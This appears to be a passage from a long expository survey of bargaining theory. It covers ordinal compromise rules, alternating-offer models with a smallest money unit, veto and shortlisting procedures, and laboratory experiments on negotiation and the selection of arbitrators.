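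If the husband puts the domestic holiday first, the two top demands conflict immediately. The rule then keeps only the kitchen, which is all that the possible deals have in common, even though each of those deals would have satisfied more of the couple's demands. Zhang and Zhang accept this waste to get a single answer that favours neither party.

Shapley's impossibility result does not apply here because each party's order of demands also shows how firmly it defends each one, which a ranking of outcomes does not. Zhang and Zhang use this order as a substitute for attitudes to risk. A party that gives a disputed demand top priority wins it if the other party gives it lower priority. If both give it top priority, they may reach no agreement.

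The result also depends on how the parties word their demands. Suppose a buyer insists equally on a discount and a longer warranty, and a seller insists equally on no discount and payment in advance. If they list these as four separate demands, the compromise includes the warranty and the advance payment. If each party combines its two demands into one sentence, the compromise includes none of them, even though neither party's wishes have changed.

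### Lists that never end

Kıbrıs and Sertel also consider countably infinite lists, such as prices in whole dollars with no upper limit. Suppose party 1 prefers lower prices and party 2 prefers higher ones. Party 2 has no first choice, so the parties can't take the first step of the unanimity compromise. The second definition also fails, because party 1 ranks infinitely many prices below any given price, while party 2's score rises with the price without limit. The lower of the two scores therefore has no maximum.

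For some other infinite lists, no neutral rule can select finitely many outcomes except by recommending disagreement. For example, the outcomes could be all the integers, with party 1 preferring larger numbers, party 2 preferring smaller ones, and both ranking disagreement last.

1. Rename each number n as n + 1. Party 1 still prefers larger numbers and party 2 smaller ones, so this is the same problem as before.

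2. A neutral rule must rename its choices in the same way. If it chose 7 before, it must choose 8 now.

3. Since the problem has not changed, the rule must have chosen 8 as well as 7 from the beginning. Repeating the argument gives 9, 10 and every larger number, and renaming in the other direction gives every smaller one.

If a neutral rule returns one agreement, it must therefore return them all. Kıbrıs and Sertel connect this with Shapley's theorem, where a relabelling also moves every agreement that lies between the ends but leaves the problem unchanged.

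Real lists are finite, but the example shows how much these rules depend on where a list ends. If the numbers run from −10 to 10, the compromise is 0. If party 1 gets the list extended to 30, the compromise becomes 10, though neither party has changed its ranking of the original numbers.

### Places in a ranking as hidden utilities

Counting the outcomes ranked below each outcome turns a ranking into a set of numbers. One could therefore object that the compromise rules are cardinal after all, and that they use assumed utilities instead of utilities reported by the parties.

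*Compromise by "multimatum"*, which scores an outcome by the share of outcomes ranked below it, accepts the description and calls its scores a common cardinalisation. The paper defends the method as practical but does not claim to solve the ethical problem of comparing people's utilities. It points out that economists already make such comparisons, for instance when they judge school-assignment systems by how many pupils receive their first, second or third choice.

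The objection is only partly right about the unanimity compromise, because the distances between scores do not affect which candidate it chooses. Squaring every score for both managers would change the distances, but c would still have the highest minimum score. The distances do affect a rule that maximises the sum of the scores. On the managers' original list, the sum is 6 for every candidate. After squaring, it is 26 for a and e, 20 for b and d, and 18 for c.

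The unanimity compromise assumes that third place for one party counts the same as third place for the other. Any rule that balances the parties' interests has to compare them somehow, and an arbitrator who has only the rankings has no evidence that third place is worth more to one manager than to the other. But this defence takes the list of candidates as given, and what third place means depends on which other candidates are on the list.

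### Adding and duplicating candidates

Suppose there are two candidates, x and y, and each manager prefers a different one. The unanimity compromise returns both. Now add z, so that manager 1 ranks the candidates x, z, y and manager 2 ranks them y, x, z. Both managers prefer x to z, so nobody would hire z. But x now ranks first and second, while y ranks third and first, so the rule picks x alone.

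de Clippel and Eliaz treat this as a strength. They apply the rule to a single person who ranks the options by two criteria, such as price and quality. Marketing researchers have found that adding an option clearly inferior to x, but not to y, can lead people to choose x, and they call this the attraction effect. De Clippel and Eliaz identify the properties that a person's choices must have if they come from the unanimity compromise and some pair of rankings. This gives a new characterisation of the rule and a way to test it on people's choices. An accurate description of shoppers may still be bad advice for an arbitrator.

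The rational compromise prevents some added alternatives from changing the outcome. If party 1 nominates a friend whom party 2 would never accept, the unanimity compromise can shift towards party 1, but the rational compromise removes the friend before selecting an outcome. Adding z also has no effect on the imputational compromise or the ordinal egalitarian solution, because both parties prefer x to z.

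Near-duplicates are harder to exclude. Suppose party 2 adds two candidates, e′ and e″, with almost the same training and experience as e. Party 1 sees little difference among the three and happens to rank them in the opposite order from party 2.

- Party 1's ranking: a, b, c, d, e″, e′, e
- Party 2's ranking: e, e′, e″, d, c, b, a

Both managers still prefer every candidate to an empty post, and all seven candidates are Pareto-optimal. But c is now fifth for party 2, and d is fourth for both, so all four rules in the table pick d, even though neither manager has changed their view of c or d. With two more duplicates, the rules would pick someone from e's group. Nash's rule would still choose b, because b has a Nash product of 27 and each duplicate has one of about 10.

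A different neutral and anonymous rule based on the same rankings would not solve the problem. Suppose such a rule still picked c from the longer list. Candidate c is third for party 1 and fifth for party 2, and e″ has the same ranks with the parties swapped, so the rule would have to pick e″ as well.

An arbitrator could treat the three similar candidates as one, but the rankings don't show which candidates are similar. Candidates e and e′ are neighbours in both rankings, but so are b and c. To distinguish the two pairs, the arbitrator has to know how alike the candidates in each pair are, or how strongly the managers prefer one to the other.

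The arbitrator could restore c by giving each of the three candidates a third of the usual weight when counting, instead of merging them. *Compromise by "multimatum"* studies weights of this kind for infinitely many outcomes and proves that suitable weights can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the compromise, unless it is either party's favourite. The paper says that the weights should be a natural measure of size that the parties accept, but it leaves open how to derive them.

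The best protection is to settle the list before the parties know which additions would help them, or to have someone else, such as a personnel department, draw it up. Letting each manager add the same number of candidates is less reliable. If party 1 responds with two duplicates of a, the additions cancel out and c is in the middle again. But if the list is made up entirely of nominations and each manager nominates only people like their own favourite, c never gets onto it.

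## Whether a very fine grid of outcomes behaves like a continuum

Two parties can divide $100 in whole cents in 10,001 ways. Treating this finite list as a continuum seems harmless, because any division of the $100 is within half a cent of one on the list.

An arbitrator who knows the parties' cardinal utilities can safely treat a very fine grid of outcomes as a continuum. If one person's utility equals the amount of money they receive and the other's equals the square root of the amount they receive, Nash's solution gives the second person a third of a perfectly divisible $100, as in the tariff talks. When the money can be divided only into whole cents, the Nash product is largest when the second person gets $33.33, and smaller coins would bring the two answers arbitrarily close.

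Rankings cause more trouble. A compromise rule picks the middle of the grid, which depends on how the outcomes are spaced. Under the unanimity compromise, the neighbours with the square shed get a smaller one if they list the possible sheds by side length in whole millimetres than if they list them by floor area in whole square centimetres. Finer units don't remove this difference, because the spacing adds information that the rankings lack.

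In both examples an arbitrator applies a formula. If the parties instead have to reach agreement by making offers, a grid with millions of divisions can behave very differently from a continuum, even when the parties know each other's cardinal utilities.

### Alternating offers with perfectly divisible money

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of such talks in 1982. Two parties divide an amount A. Party 1 proposes a division, and party 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal one round later. They take turns in this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party values a dollar received one round later at δ dollars now, where δ, the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. If they never agree, neither gets anything.

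Suppose that whoever proposes always asks for the same amount, x. The other party gets A − x if it accepts. If it refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer asks for as much as it can without causing a refusal, so the two amounts are equal:

A − x = δx, and therefore x = A/(1 + δ).

With $100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer asks for $52.63 and the other party accepts $47.37.

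Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a shorter proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the most a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least.

1. A party that refuses becomes the proposer and gets at most M, which is worth δM now. It will therefore accept any offer above δM. By offering just over δM, the proposer can secure almost A − δM, so m is at least A − δM.

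2. A party that refuses can also count on at least m, which is worth δm now. It will not settle for less, so M is at most A − δm.

3. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal, and both are A/(1 + δ).

The parties therefore agree at once. Step 1 requires perfectly divisible money, because the proposer must be able to exceed δM by an arbitrarily small amount.

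### From fast offers to Nash's solution

Going first is an advantage, but a small one if offers come quickly. At 10% yearly interest and one offer a day, the first proposer's share of $100 exceeds $50 by less than a cent. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and each party's share approaches A/2, which is Nash's solution for two risk-neutral parties.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this link more generally. They also studied talks in which the parties don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries a small probability p that the negotiation collapses. The proof is short for this version. Let u1 and u2 be the parties' utilities when party 1 proposes, v1 and v2 their utilities when party 2 proposes, and 0 the utility of a collapse. Each proposer offers exactly what the other could expect from refusing,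 so

u2 = (1 − p)v2 and v1 = (1 − p)u1.

It follows that u1·u2 = (1 − p)·u1·v2 = v1·v2, so both proposals have the same Nash product. On the edge of a convex region, two different points with equal products lie on opposite sides of the point with the largest product. As p shrinks, both proposals converge to that point, which is Nash's solution.

When the parties' only reason to settle is to avoid delay, the more patient one does better. If two risk-neutral parties discount the future at yearly rates r1 and r2, party 1's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2). A party with a 5% rate thus gets two thirds against one with a 10% rate. In the 1986 paper, Binmore and colleagues conclude that anyone who applies Nash's solution should choose utilities that reflect the parties' actual incentive to settle.

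Short rounds also make practical sense because, as Binmore and colleagues point out in their survey, a party that has just refused an offer has no reason to wait before making its own.

### What a smallest coin changes

Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1990), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, kept Rubinstein's game but required every payment to be a multiple of a smallest unit. They proved that if offers come fast enough, every efficient division is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

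Suppose two people dividing $100 both expect party 1 to get $99, whoever proposes. Interest is 10% a year and a round takes one minute, so waiting one round costs party 1 about 0.002 cents. If money were perfectly divisible, party 2 could ask for an extra 0.001 cents and party 1 would rather accept than wait, so the expected division would not be an equilibrium. But if they can divide the money only into whole cents, the smallest extra demand is one cent, over 500 times what party 1 loses by waiting, so party 1 refuses and party 2 gains nothing by asking.

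The general proof works the same way for any division of A into shares s1 and s2 that are both multiples of g. Each party always proposes this division, accepts any offer that gives it at least its share, and refuses anything less. These strategies don't depend on earlier play, so it is enough to check that neither party gains by departing from them once.

1. A proposer who asks for less than its share simply gets less. If it asks for more, the other party refuses, and the proposer gets its usual share one round late.

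2. A party that refuses its full share gets the same share one round later, so it does better to accept.

3. If party i is offered less than its share, accepting gives it at most si − g. Refusing gives it si one round later, which is worth δsi now. Refusing is at least as good if g ≥ (1 − δ)si.

Neither share can exceed A, so these strategies support every division if g ≥ (1 − δ)A, that is, if the smallest coin is worth at least the value lost by delaying the whole amount by one round. This condition holds for any coin size if offers follow one another quickly enough.

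The largest amount for which the condition holds is g/(1 − δ). At 10% yearly interest, it comes to the following.

| Time between offers | Largest amount, in whole cents | Largest amount, in whole dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $36.50 | $3,650 |
| One hour | $876 | $87,600 |
| One minute | $52,560 | about $5.3 million |
| One second | $3,153,600 | about $315 million |

When two risk-neutral people divide $50,000 in whole cents and make one offer a minute, all 5,000,001 possible divisions are equilibria, including the two that give one person everything. Risk aversion lowers the largest sum for which every division is an equilibrium at that pace. If both people's utility is the square root of the money, that sum falls by half, to about $26,280.

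The same condition also allows delay, which never happens in Rubinstein's equilibrium. Suppose the parties expect to refuse each other's demands for a week and then divide the $50,000 equally. If either departs from this plan, both switch to the equilibrium that gives that party nothing. Neither wants to depart, so two rational and fully informed people can waste a week. Van Damme and colleagues show that such threats can support almost any agreement in any round, even one that leaves some of the money undivided. The only exceptions are endless disagreement and an agreement that gives both parties nothing.

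### Smaller coins or faster offers

For amounts above the limit, the coin matters less and less. Let M and m again be the most and the least that a proposer can get. In whole units of money, the other party's price for accepting is δM or δm, rounded up to the next unit. So, leaving aside exact ties,

M = A − [δm] and m = A − [δM],

where the square brackets stand for rounding up. These equations make M − [δM] equal to m − [δm]. Rounding up adds less than one unit, so (1 − δ)M and (1 − δ)m differ by less than g. The gap between the best and worst equilibrium is therefore less than g/(1 − δ), however large the amount. If two people divide $1 million in whole cents at one offer an hour, the first proposer's share can vary by less than $876, or under 0.1% of the total.

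This bound explains why the order of the two limits matters. If the time between offers stays fixed and the coin shrinks, the bound falls to zero and only Rubinstein's division remains. If the coin stays fixed and the offers come faster, the range of equilibria grows until it includes every division. If both shrink in proportion, the bound stays the same, so tenths of a cent with six-second rounds give $52,560, as do whole cents with one-minute rounds. A grid is fine enough to replace a continuum only if its steps are small compared with the loss from one refusal.

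That complicates the link with Nash's solution, which depends on making the rounds very short. With real money, the rounds must be short enough to make the advantage of going first negligible, but long enough for a refusal to cost much more than a cent. One-hour rounds meet both conditions when the parties divide $1 million, since going first is worth only about $3. No round length meets both when they divide a few cents.

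On a grid, a very distant deadline can also have a very different effect from no deadline at all. Suppose the $50,000 talks have one-minute rounds and end after a fixed number of them, with party 2 making the last proposal. In the last round, party 1 will accept a single cent, so party 2 can count on all but a cent. One round earlier, party 2 will therefore refuse to give up more than a cent, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Party 1 gets at most one cent, even if the deadline is 50 years away. If money were perfectly divisible, party 1 could exploit party 2's tiny loss from waiting each round, and over 50 years these gains would add up to 49.7% of the total.

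### Short lists and several issues

The coin is only one source of gaps between agreements. Muthoo (1991) proved in *A Note on Bargaining over a Finite Number of Feasible Agreements* that any Pareto-optimal agreement in any finite set can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome of Rubinstein's game if the rounds are short enough.

When the list is short, every outcome on it can be an equilibrium even if the rounds are not very short. Suppose the two managers make alternating offers, and each refusal carries some risk that the talks collapse and the post stays empty. Suppose also that both always propose a. If party 2 offers b instead, party 1 can accept b, which is worth 9 to it, or hold out for a, which is worth 10. It holds out as long as the risk of collapse is at most 10%. The same calculation gives a limit of 20% for e, 25% for c, 50% for d and about 56% for b. Candidate b, Nash's choice,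 is the most robust, but all five are equilibria if a refusal carries a risk of 10% or less.

The contest of threats still selects b from this list, because a party can create as much risk as it needs. In alternating offers, the rules set the risk, and when that risk is 10%, party 2 can safely insist on c. The parties can also repeat an offer for as long as they like, which some other procedures forbid.

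The managers might try to avoid this problem by negotiating over several posts at once. Younghwan In (2006), in *A note on multi-issue bargaining with a finite set of alternatives*, considered two procedures, one that settles the issues one at a time and one that leaves the agenda unrestricted. When the parties lose little by refusing an offer, both procedures have many equilibrium agreements, some reached only after arbitrarily long delays. Settling one issue at a time also allows many inefficient agreements, even if the parties' strategies ignore the past. For example, each manager might get their way on the post they care less about, although both would prefer to trade.

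With three or more parties, even perfectly divisible money may not lead to a single outcome. In an example from Shaked, described in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, three parties take turns to propose and all must agree. Every division is an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least one half. In 1996, Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano found a different procedure that has a single, efficient outcome for larger groups. But *Multilateral Bargaining with Discrete Surplus* (Maurya, 2015) shows that this procedure also has many equilibria, some very inefficient, when the parties are patient and can't divide the surplus perfectly.

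### Whether such small effects matter in practice

Van Damme and colleagues presume that a cent, or a minute's interest, is too small to affect real behaviour, so they do not predict that people haggling over $50,000 will agree to absurd divisions. They object that Rubinstein's model relies on the tiny loss of interest from waiting while ignoring the smallest unit of money, which works against it. They think a theorist should include both or neither. Leaving out both doesn't give a single answer either. If the parties lose nothing by waiting, neither has a reason to accept even slightly less than it expects, so every division is an equilibrium even when money is perfectly divisible.

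In their survey, Binmore and colleagues accept that the result holds for a dollar divided into whole cents when δ is above 0.99. They defend the continuum on the grounds that people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in the cost of delay. This helps if people treat a short delay as noticeably costly. But someone who cannot perceive 0.002 cents of lost interest is more likely to treat the delay as free, and then there is again no single answer.

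A better defence is that refusals often cost much more than interest. Suppose each refusal in the $50,000 talks carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse. Replacing 1 − δ with 0.001 in the bound gives a range of less than $10. The simple strategies could make every division an equilibrium only if the chance of collapse were at most one in five million. Or suppose a strike destroys 1% of a $10 million surplus each day, and the union and the employer exchange one offer a day in whole thousands of dollars. The range is then less than $100,000, or 1% of the total. Treating the possible agreements as a continuum is reasonable in both cases.

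In quick talks with almost no risk of collapse, the equilibrium argument doesn't favour an even split over any other division. If people still tend to split the money evenly, something else must explain it, perhaps a shared belief that equal shares are fair.

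## Procedures that use only rankings, in theory and in the laboratory

An arbitrator can apply the unanimity compromise, but two managers without one have to make each other offers. If they can repeat offers as often as they like, each can keep insisting on the same candidate, and any of the five appointments can result. This changes if neither manager may propose a candidate whom either of them has already rejected.

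### Offers that neither party can repeat

Anbarci (1993), in *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution*, analysed a procedure in which party 1 proposes a candidate. If party 2 accepts, that candidate gets the job. A veto removes the candidate from the list, and party 2 then proposes another. In Anbarci's version, the talks end in disagreement if the parties veto everyone. Hazon and colleagues assume that both parties prefer every candidate to disagreement, so the last one left on the list gets the job.

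With five candidates, the talks end after at most four vetoes. Party 2 responds in the first and third rounds and party 1 in the second and fourth, so each has two vetoes. Party 1 can save its vetoes for d and e and propose only a, b and c, which guarantees that it gets one of those three. Party 2 can avoid a and b in the same way. Only c is consistent with both guarantees, so c gets the job.

The talks might look like ordinary haggling. Party 1 proposes a, and party 2 vetoes it. Party 2 proposes e, and party 1 vetoes it. They then propose and veto b and d in the same way, leaving only c.

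If the number of outcomes m is odd, each party has (m − 1)/2 vetoes. If m is even, party 1, which opens, has m/2 − 1 vetoes and party 2 has m/2, so opening is a disadvantage. With two outcomes, for example, party 1 has to propose one of them, and party 2 takes whichever it prefers.

Because the talks must end and neither party is indifferent between any two outcomes, the parties can reason backwards from the last round, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to the same outcome. The deadline in the $50,000 talks also led to a single outcome, but the party that proposed last took almost everything. Acting last gives no such advantage here, because only one outcome is left by the last round.

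The assumption about disagreement matters because a party has to make an offer on each of its turns. A manager who would rather leave the post empty than hire d might have to propose d. The managers should therefore start by removing every candidate that either of them would refuse.

### When both parties dislike the same candidates

Vetoes do not always leave a single candidate. Suppose party 1 still ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, but party 2 ranks them c, b, a, d, e. Each party would use its two vetoes on d and e, which leaves a, b and c.

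Hazon and colleagues found simple equilibrium strategies for such cases. A party's reject list at any point is its lowest-ranked remaining outcomes, one for each veto it has left. The party whose turn it is proposes an outcome on both reject lists if there is one, and otherwise proposes the remaining outcome that the other party ranks lowest. The other party accepts only if the offer is at least as good for it as what the rest of the talks would lead to.

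In the example, the talks go as follows.

1. Party 1 proposes d, which neither wants, and party 2 has to spend a veto on it.
2. Party 2 does the same with e. Candidates a, b and c remain, and each party has one veto left.
3. Party 1 proposes a, which party 2 vetoes. Party 2 proposes c, which party 1 vetoes. Candidate b gets the job.

Proposing someone whom nobody wants can help a party because it uses up the other side's vetoes. Suppose party 2 skips step 2 and proposes its favourite, c. Party 1 vetoes c and proposes e. Party 2 has to use its last veto on e, and party 1 then chooses a over b. Party 2 gets its third choice, a, when it could have had b by following step 2.

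The strategies work because of how many outcomes the two reject lists leave out. If the lists share k outcomes, together they cover m − 1 − k, which leaves k + 1 on neither list, whether m is odd or even. Once the parties have used up the outcomes they both dislike, k is zero, and the talks end at the one outcome on neither list. A program can compute its next move in time proportional to the length of the list.

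The final outcome is therefore high in both rankings, and Hazon and colleagues prove that it is always a rational compromise. They assume that both parties prefer every outcome to disagreement, so it is also the unanimity compromise. When the rule returns two outcomes, the one reached depends on who opens. If the result changes when the other party opens, the two results are the two outcomes that the rule returns.

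This gives the rational compromise a basis that it lacked when it was only a formula for arbitrators. Kıbrıs and Sertel had written that its relevance to real bargaining depended on finding a game that leads self-interested parties to it. The tie-breaking is arbitrary, though, and the managers might well toss a coin to decide who goes first.

Anbarci also showed that as the number of outcomes grows, if they are spread evenly over the region in the utility diagram, the result converges to the area monotonic solution. Anbarci and Bigelow (1994), in *The area monotonic solution to the cooperative bargaining problem*, define this as the point on the frontier where a straight line from the disagreement point divides the region into two equal areas.

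It is the limit of the equal-area rule, which balances the number of outcomes each party prefers to the chosen one. In the diagram, the outcomes party 1 prefers lie to the right of the chosen point, and those party 2 prefers lie above it. The line from the disagreement point to the chosen point halves the rectangle below and to the left of the chosen point, so it halves the whole region when the areas to the right of and above that point are equal.

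However, whether the outcomes are evenly spread depends on the utility scales. If we square party 1's utilities, outcomes that were evenly spread crowd towards the low end of its scale. The parties still make the same offers and reach the same outcome, but the theorem no longer applies to the new diagram.

### Not knowing the other party's ranking

The equilibrium strategies require each party to know both rankings. A party that knows only its own ranking can still veto every outcome on its reject list, accept any other, and propose only outcomes it would accept. This guarantees an outcome in roughly the top half of its ranking, such as the top three of five or the top four of seven. Hazon and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a better outcome.

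If both managers play this way on their original list, they still hire c, because c is the only candidate on neither reject list. Knowing each other's rankings would make no difference. In the example where both dislike d and e, they could hire a, b or c, depending on who proposes what first.

Erlich and colleagues also showed that when only one party knows both rankings, that party can use its knowledge to get a better result. In the same example, party 1 can open by offering a. A cautious party 2 accepts, because a is one of its top three and it does not know that it could have had b.

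An uninformed party can also be bluffed. Suppose party 1 convinces party 2 that it ranks the candidates a, d, e, b, c. Party 1's supposed reject list is b and c, and party 2's is d and e, so party 2 expects a to get the job whatever it does. Party 1 actually prefers b and c to d and e, but it gets a by vetoing b and c. Hazon and colleagues use a similar case to prove that no pair of strategies, each based only on a party's own ranking, is in equilibrium for all possible rankings.

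### Seven cities and 150 students

Hazon and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 people recruited through computer science programmes. Participants negotiated over which of seven cities to choose for a company retreat. Each received a ranking and saw the other side's, so nobody could bluff. One hundred participants negotiated in 50 pairs, and the other 50 faced a program that followed the equilibrium strategies. Nobody knew whether they were facing a person or a program. Each group went through ten pairs of rankings, for 500 negotiations per group. After discarding negotiations with suspiciously fast or slow responses, the researchers had 462 between people and 478 with the program.

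When two people negotiated, the equilibrium city was the most common result for eight of the ten pairs of rankings. For the other two, it came second to the other rational compromise. Overall, 56% of negotiations ended at the equilibrium city and 69% at some rational compromise.

However, people rarely made the offers that the strategies prescribe. Under 20% of offers matched the strategies for any pair of rankings, although more than 60% of the decisions to accept or refuse did. If both sides had followed the strategies, they would have gone through all seven cities, but the actual pairs agreed after an average of 2.2 offers, often because one person proposed the equilibrium city early and the other accepted.

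Hazon and colleagues call these early offers shortcuts and are surprised that people often depart from the strategies yet still reach the predicted outcome. But the low figure for offers makes people look more irrational than they were, because the game has other equilibria with the same outcome. On the managers' original list, party 1 could open with c. If party 2 vetoed c, it would have only one veto left, and the talks would end at b, which it likes less. Party 2 therefore does best to accept c, which ends the talks in one round. The same reasoning works whenever the two reject lists don't overlap, as in three of the ten pairs of rankings.

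When the lists overlap, a shortcut can leave a participant with a worse outcome. In one case, both sides ranked Tokyo, Rome and Paris at the bottom. The human's favourite was Buenos Aires, which was also the equilibrium outcome, and the program's favourite was London. The program opened with Tokyo, and nearly everyone vetoed it. The right reply was to propose Rome or Paris, but about a quarter of the participants proposed Buenos Aires. The program vetoed it and could then steer the talks to London. This mistake explains only part of the result, since 29 of the 47 negotiations ended at London and 10 at Buenos Aires.

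The program's average result was better than that of people in the same role for seven of the ten pairs of rankings, by 0.3 to 1.1 places, with no clear difference for the other three. The equilibrium city was the most common result for seven of the ten pairs, after an average of 4.7 offers.

Earlier programs that followed equilibrium strategies had often done badly against people. Hazon and colleagues suggest that this one succeeded because it starts with offers that the other person has good reason to refuse, then moves up that person's ranking. It never needs the person to accept a bad offer, and it can exploit mistakes.

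In one of the ten cases, both sides had the same ranking, with New York at the top, and both knew it. Yet only 30 of 48 human pairs chose New York. Choosing it requires no theory of bargaining, so some participants were probably confused or not trying very hard, which is a reason for caution about the human data.

### How parties choose an arbitrator

Unions and employers often settle disputes by arbitration, and they usually have a say in choosing the arbitrator. An agency sends both sides the same short list of names. The two sides can't easily split an arbitrator or pay each other to accept one, so their problem closely resembles the managers'.

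de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied a common method called veto-rank. With five names, each side secretly vetoes two and ranks the other three. Of the names that nobody vetoed, the one with the best combined rank wins, and a random draw breaks ties. If both sides are honest, the winner is Pareto-optimal and neither side gets one of its two worst names.

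Honesty is often a mistake, though. Suppose party 1 ranks the names a, b, c, d, e and party 2 ranks them b, a, c, d, e. If both are honest, they veto d and e, and the result is a draw between a and b. Party 1 can do better by vetoing b instead of d, which makes a the winner. But if party 2 likewise vetoes a instead of d, the arbitrator is c, whom both parties like less than either a or b.

Records from New Jersey suggest that such situations arise in practice. Between 1985 and 1996, unions and public employers there often vetoed the same arbitrators, so their preferences were not completely opposed. De Clippel and colleagues also found 249 cases in which an employer considered the same two arbitrators twice without using either in between. In about a third of these cases, the employer reversed its ranking of the two. The reversals may be strategic, but a change of lawyer could also explain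 them.

De Clippel and colleagues propose shortlisting, in which one party picks three of the five names and the other chooses the arbitrator from those three. The first party does best to list its favourite among the other party's top three, along with the other party's two worst names. They prove that shortlisting leads to the only result that is Pareto-optimal, spares each side its two worst names, and can come from a two-step procedure whichever side goes first. They wanted as few steps as possible because people are bad at reasoning backwards through many rounds.

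They then tested both methods on 158 students at New York University. Each student played 40 rounds and earned between nothing and $1 per round, in steps of 25 cents, depending on the result's place in their assigned ranking. The table gives the share of results that were not Pareto-optimal or were among a party's two worst options. Party 1's ranking was always a, b, c, d, e.

| Party 2's ranking | Veto-rank | Shortlisting | Random play |
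|---|---|---|---|
| e, d, c, b, a | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| b, a, c, d, e | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| c, b, a, d, e | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| e, c, a, b, d | 21% | 10% | 60% |

At most half of the participants were honest under veto-rank, and in the last row only 26% were. Shortlisting did better in every row, though the difference in the third is too small to mean much. In the last three rows, a pair earned only 3 to 5 cents more per round under shortlisting, out of a total of about $1.26 to $1.72.

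The third row is the example in which alternating offers lead to b, the second choice of both parties. Under shortlisting, a selfish party 1 offers a, d and e, and party 2 should choose a. Some participants in the role of party 2 instead picked d or e, which left both parties worse off. These choices account for all but one of the inefficient results in that row. In the second row, where no compromise was available, almost nobody retaliated. De Clippel and colleagues conclude that people punish a greedy list when the other party could have offered something fairer. Many participants seem to have expected such punishment, since 42% of those who drew up the list in the third row included b.

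This is a problem for the theory behind shortlisting, which assumes that people care only about their own result. It is also a reason to prefer procedures that lead to b.

Some arbitration agencies use alternate striking, a procedure that needs only the parties' rankings. The parties take turns crossing a name off the list, and the last name left wins. For example, party 1 crosses off c, party 2 crosses off a, and after they have removed d and e, b is left. In *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, Anbarci (2006) found that adding "bad" alternatives can affect the result of alternate striking but not that of his own procedure. He also showed that both procedures converge to the equal-area solution as the number of outcomes grows.

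### Bargaining over who draws up the shortlist

Shortlisting favours whoever draws up the list. In the example, party 1 can get a if it draws up the list, and party 2 can get c if it does so instead. Tossing a coin to decide who draws up the list is fair beforehand, but the result still favours one side.

*Compromising on Compromise Rules* avoids this by letting the parties decide how long the list is and who draws it up. For example, party 1 chooses the length, and party 2 then chooses whether to draw up the list or pick from it.

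| Names on the list | Result if party 1 draws it up | Result if party 2 draws it up |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | a | c |
| 4 | b | b |
| 5 | c | a |

If party 1 chooses any length other than four, party 2 can choose the role that leads to c, which is party 2's favourite and party 1's third choice. So party 1 chooses four, and b gets the job. The method resembles letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice.

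All three procedures in *Compromising on Compromise Rules* lead to a unanimity compromise in only a few steps. The paper notes that countries also use shortlists to appoint Supreme Court justices. In later work, Barberà and Coelho extend the idea to choosing several people at once, such as a panel of arbitrators or a group of judges. How well this works depends on how the parties rank whole groups, which their rankings of individuals may not reveal.

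The abstract of *Compromising on Compromise Rules* describes the procedures as robust to the strategic inclusion of candidates, but they cannot be robust to every addition. When adding near-duplicates of e moves the managers' compromise from c to d, any procedure that always leads to a unanimity compromise, including alternating offers, must change its result.

A shortlist can also work on a continuum if the parties agree on how to measure it. In the tariff talks, the rules could require the candidate country to offer a set containing half of all possible tariffs. The country would offer every tariff of 50% or more, and the Union would choose 50%. On the same measure, *Compromise by "multimatum"* also recommends 50%.

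### When both parties move at once

All these remedies require the parties to take turns. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler showed in 1978 that any one-shot procedure for two parties has a wasteful Nash equilibrium for some set of preferences, unless one party always gets its way. Eric Maskin proved a related result.

The case of two candidates, x and y, shows why. Any one-shot procedure without lotteries can be written as a table in which party 1 picks a row, party 2 picks a column, and the cell where they meet contains the winner.

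1. Suppose party 1 prefers x, party 2 prefers y, and x wins in some equilibrium. If any cell in party 1's row contained y, party 2 would switch to that column. The whole row must therefore contain x, so party 1 can force x.

2. Now suppose that party 1 prefers y and party 2 prefers x. If y wins in equilibrium, the same reasoning shows that party 1 can force y too, so party 1 decides everything alone. If x wins, then party 2 has a column that contains only x.

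3. Finally, suppose both prefer y. If party 1 picks its row of x's and party 2 picks its column of x's, neither can change the result alone. They are stuck with x, although both prefer y.

If y had won in step 1, the same argument would work with the names or the parties switched. The Paris School of Economics' *A theoretical procedure to resolve a conflict between two people* (2020) compares this kind of trap to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off. But in step 3 the parties have no conflict of interest, and they could escape by changing their moves together.

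*A solution to the two-person implementation problem* (Laslier, Núñez and Sanver, 2021) gets around the result by adding a lottery that never takes place in equilibrium. Each party secretly vetoes a fixed number of outcomes, and a random draw selects one of those that remain. With five outcomes and two vetoes each, the equilibrium vetoes all fall on different outcomes and leave only one. That outcome is efficient, because if both parties preferred another, the party that vetoed it could veto the remaining outcome instead and get the one they both prefer.

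If both parties veto the same candidate, at least two candidates remain, and the winner is chosen at random. Either party would do better to move its duplicate veto to the remaining candidate it likes least. In equilibrium, therefore, the vetoes never overlap, and exactly one candidate is left. If both parties preferred another candidate, w, to this winner, only one of them would have vetoed w, and that party could have vetoed the winner instead and got w. So the equilibrium winner must be Pareto-optimal.

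Veto-rank gives each party the same number of vetoes, but the argument fails for it because the parties' rankings, not a lottery, decide among the remaining names. In an example from de Clippel and colleagues, party 1 ranks the names a, b, c, d, e and party 2 ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Party 1 vetoes e and b, and party 2 vetoes a and b, which leaves c and d. Both parties rank c above d, so c wins, although both prefer b to c. Neither party can gain by changing its vetoes while the other's stay the same. If a lottery chose between c and d, each party would have a reason to veto d instead of b.

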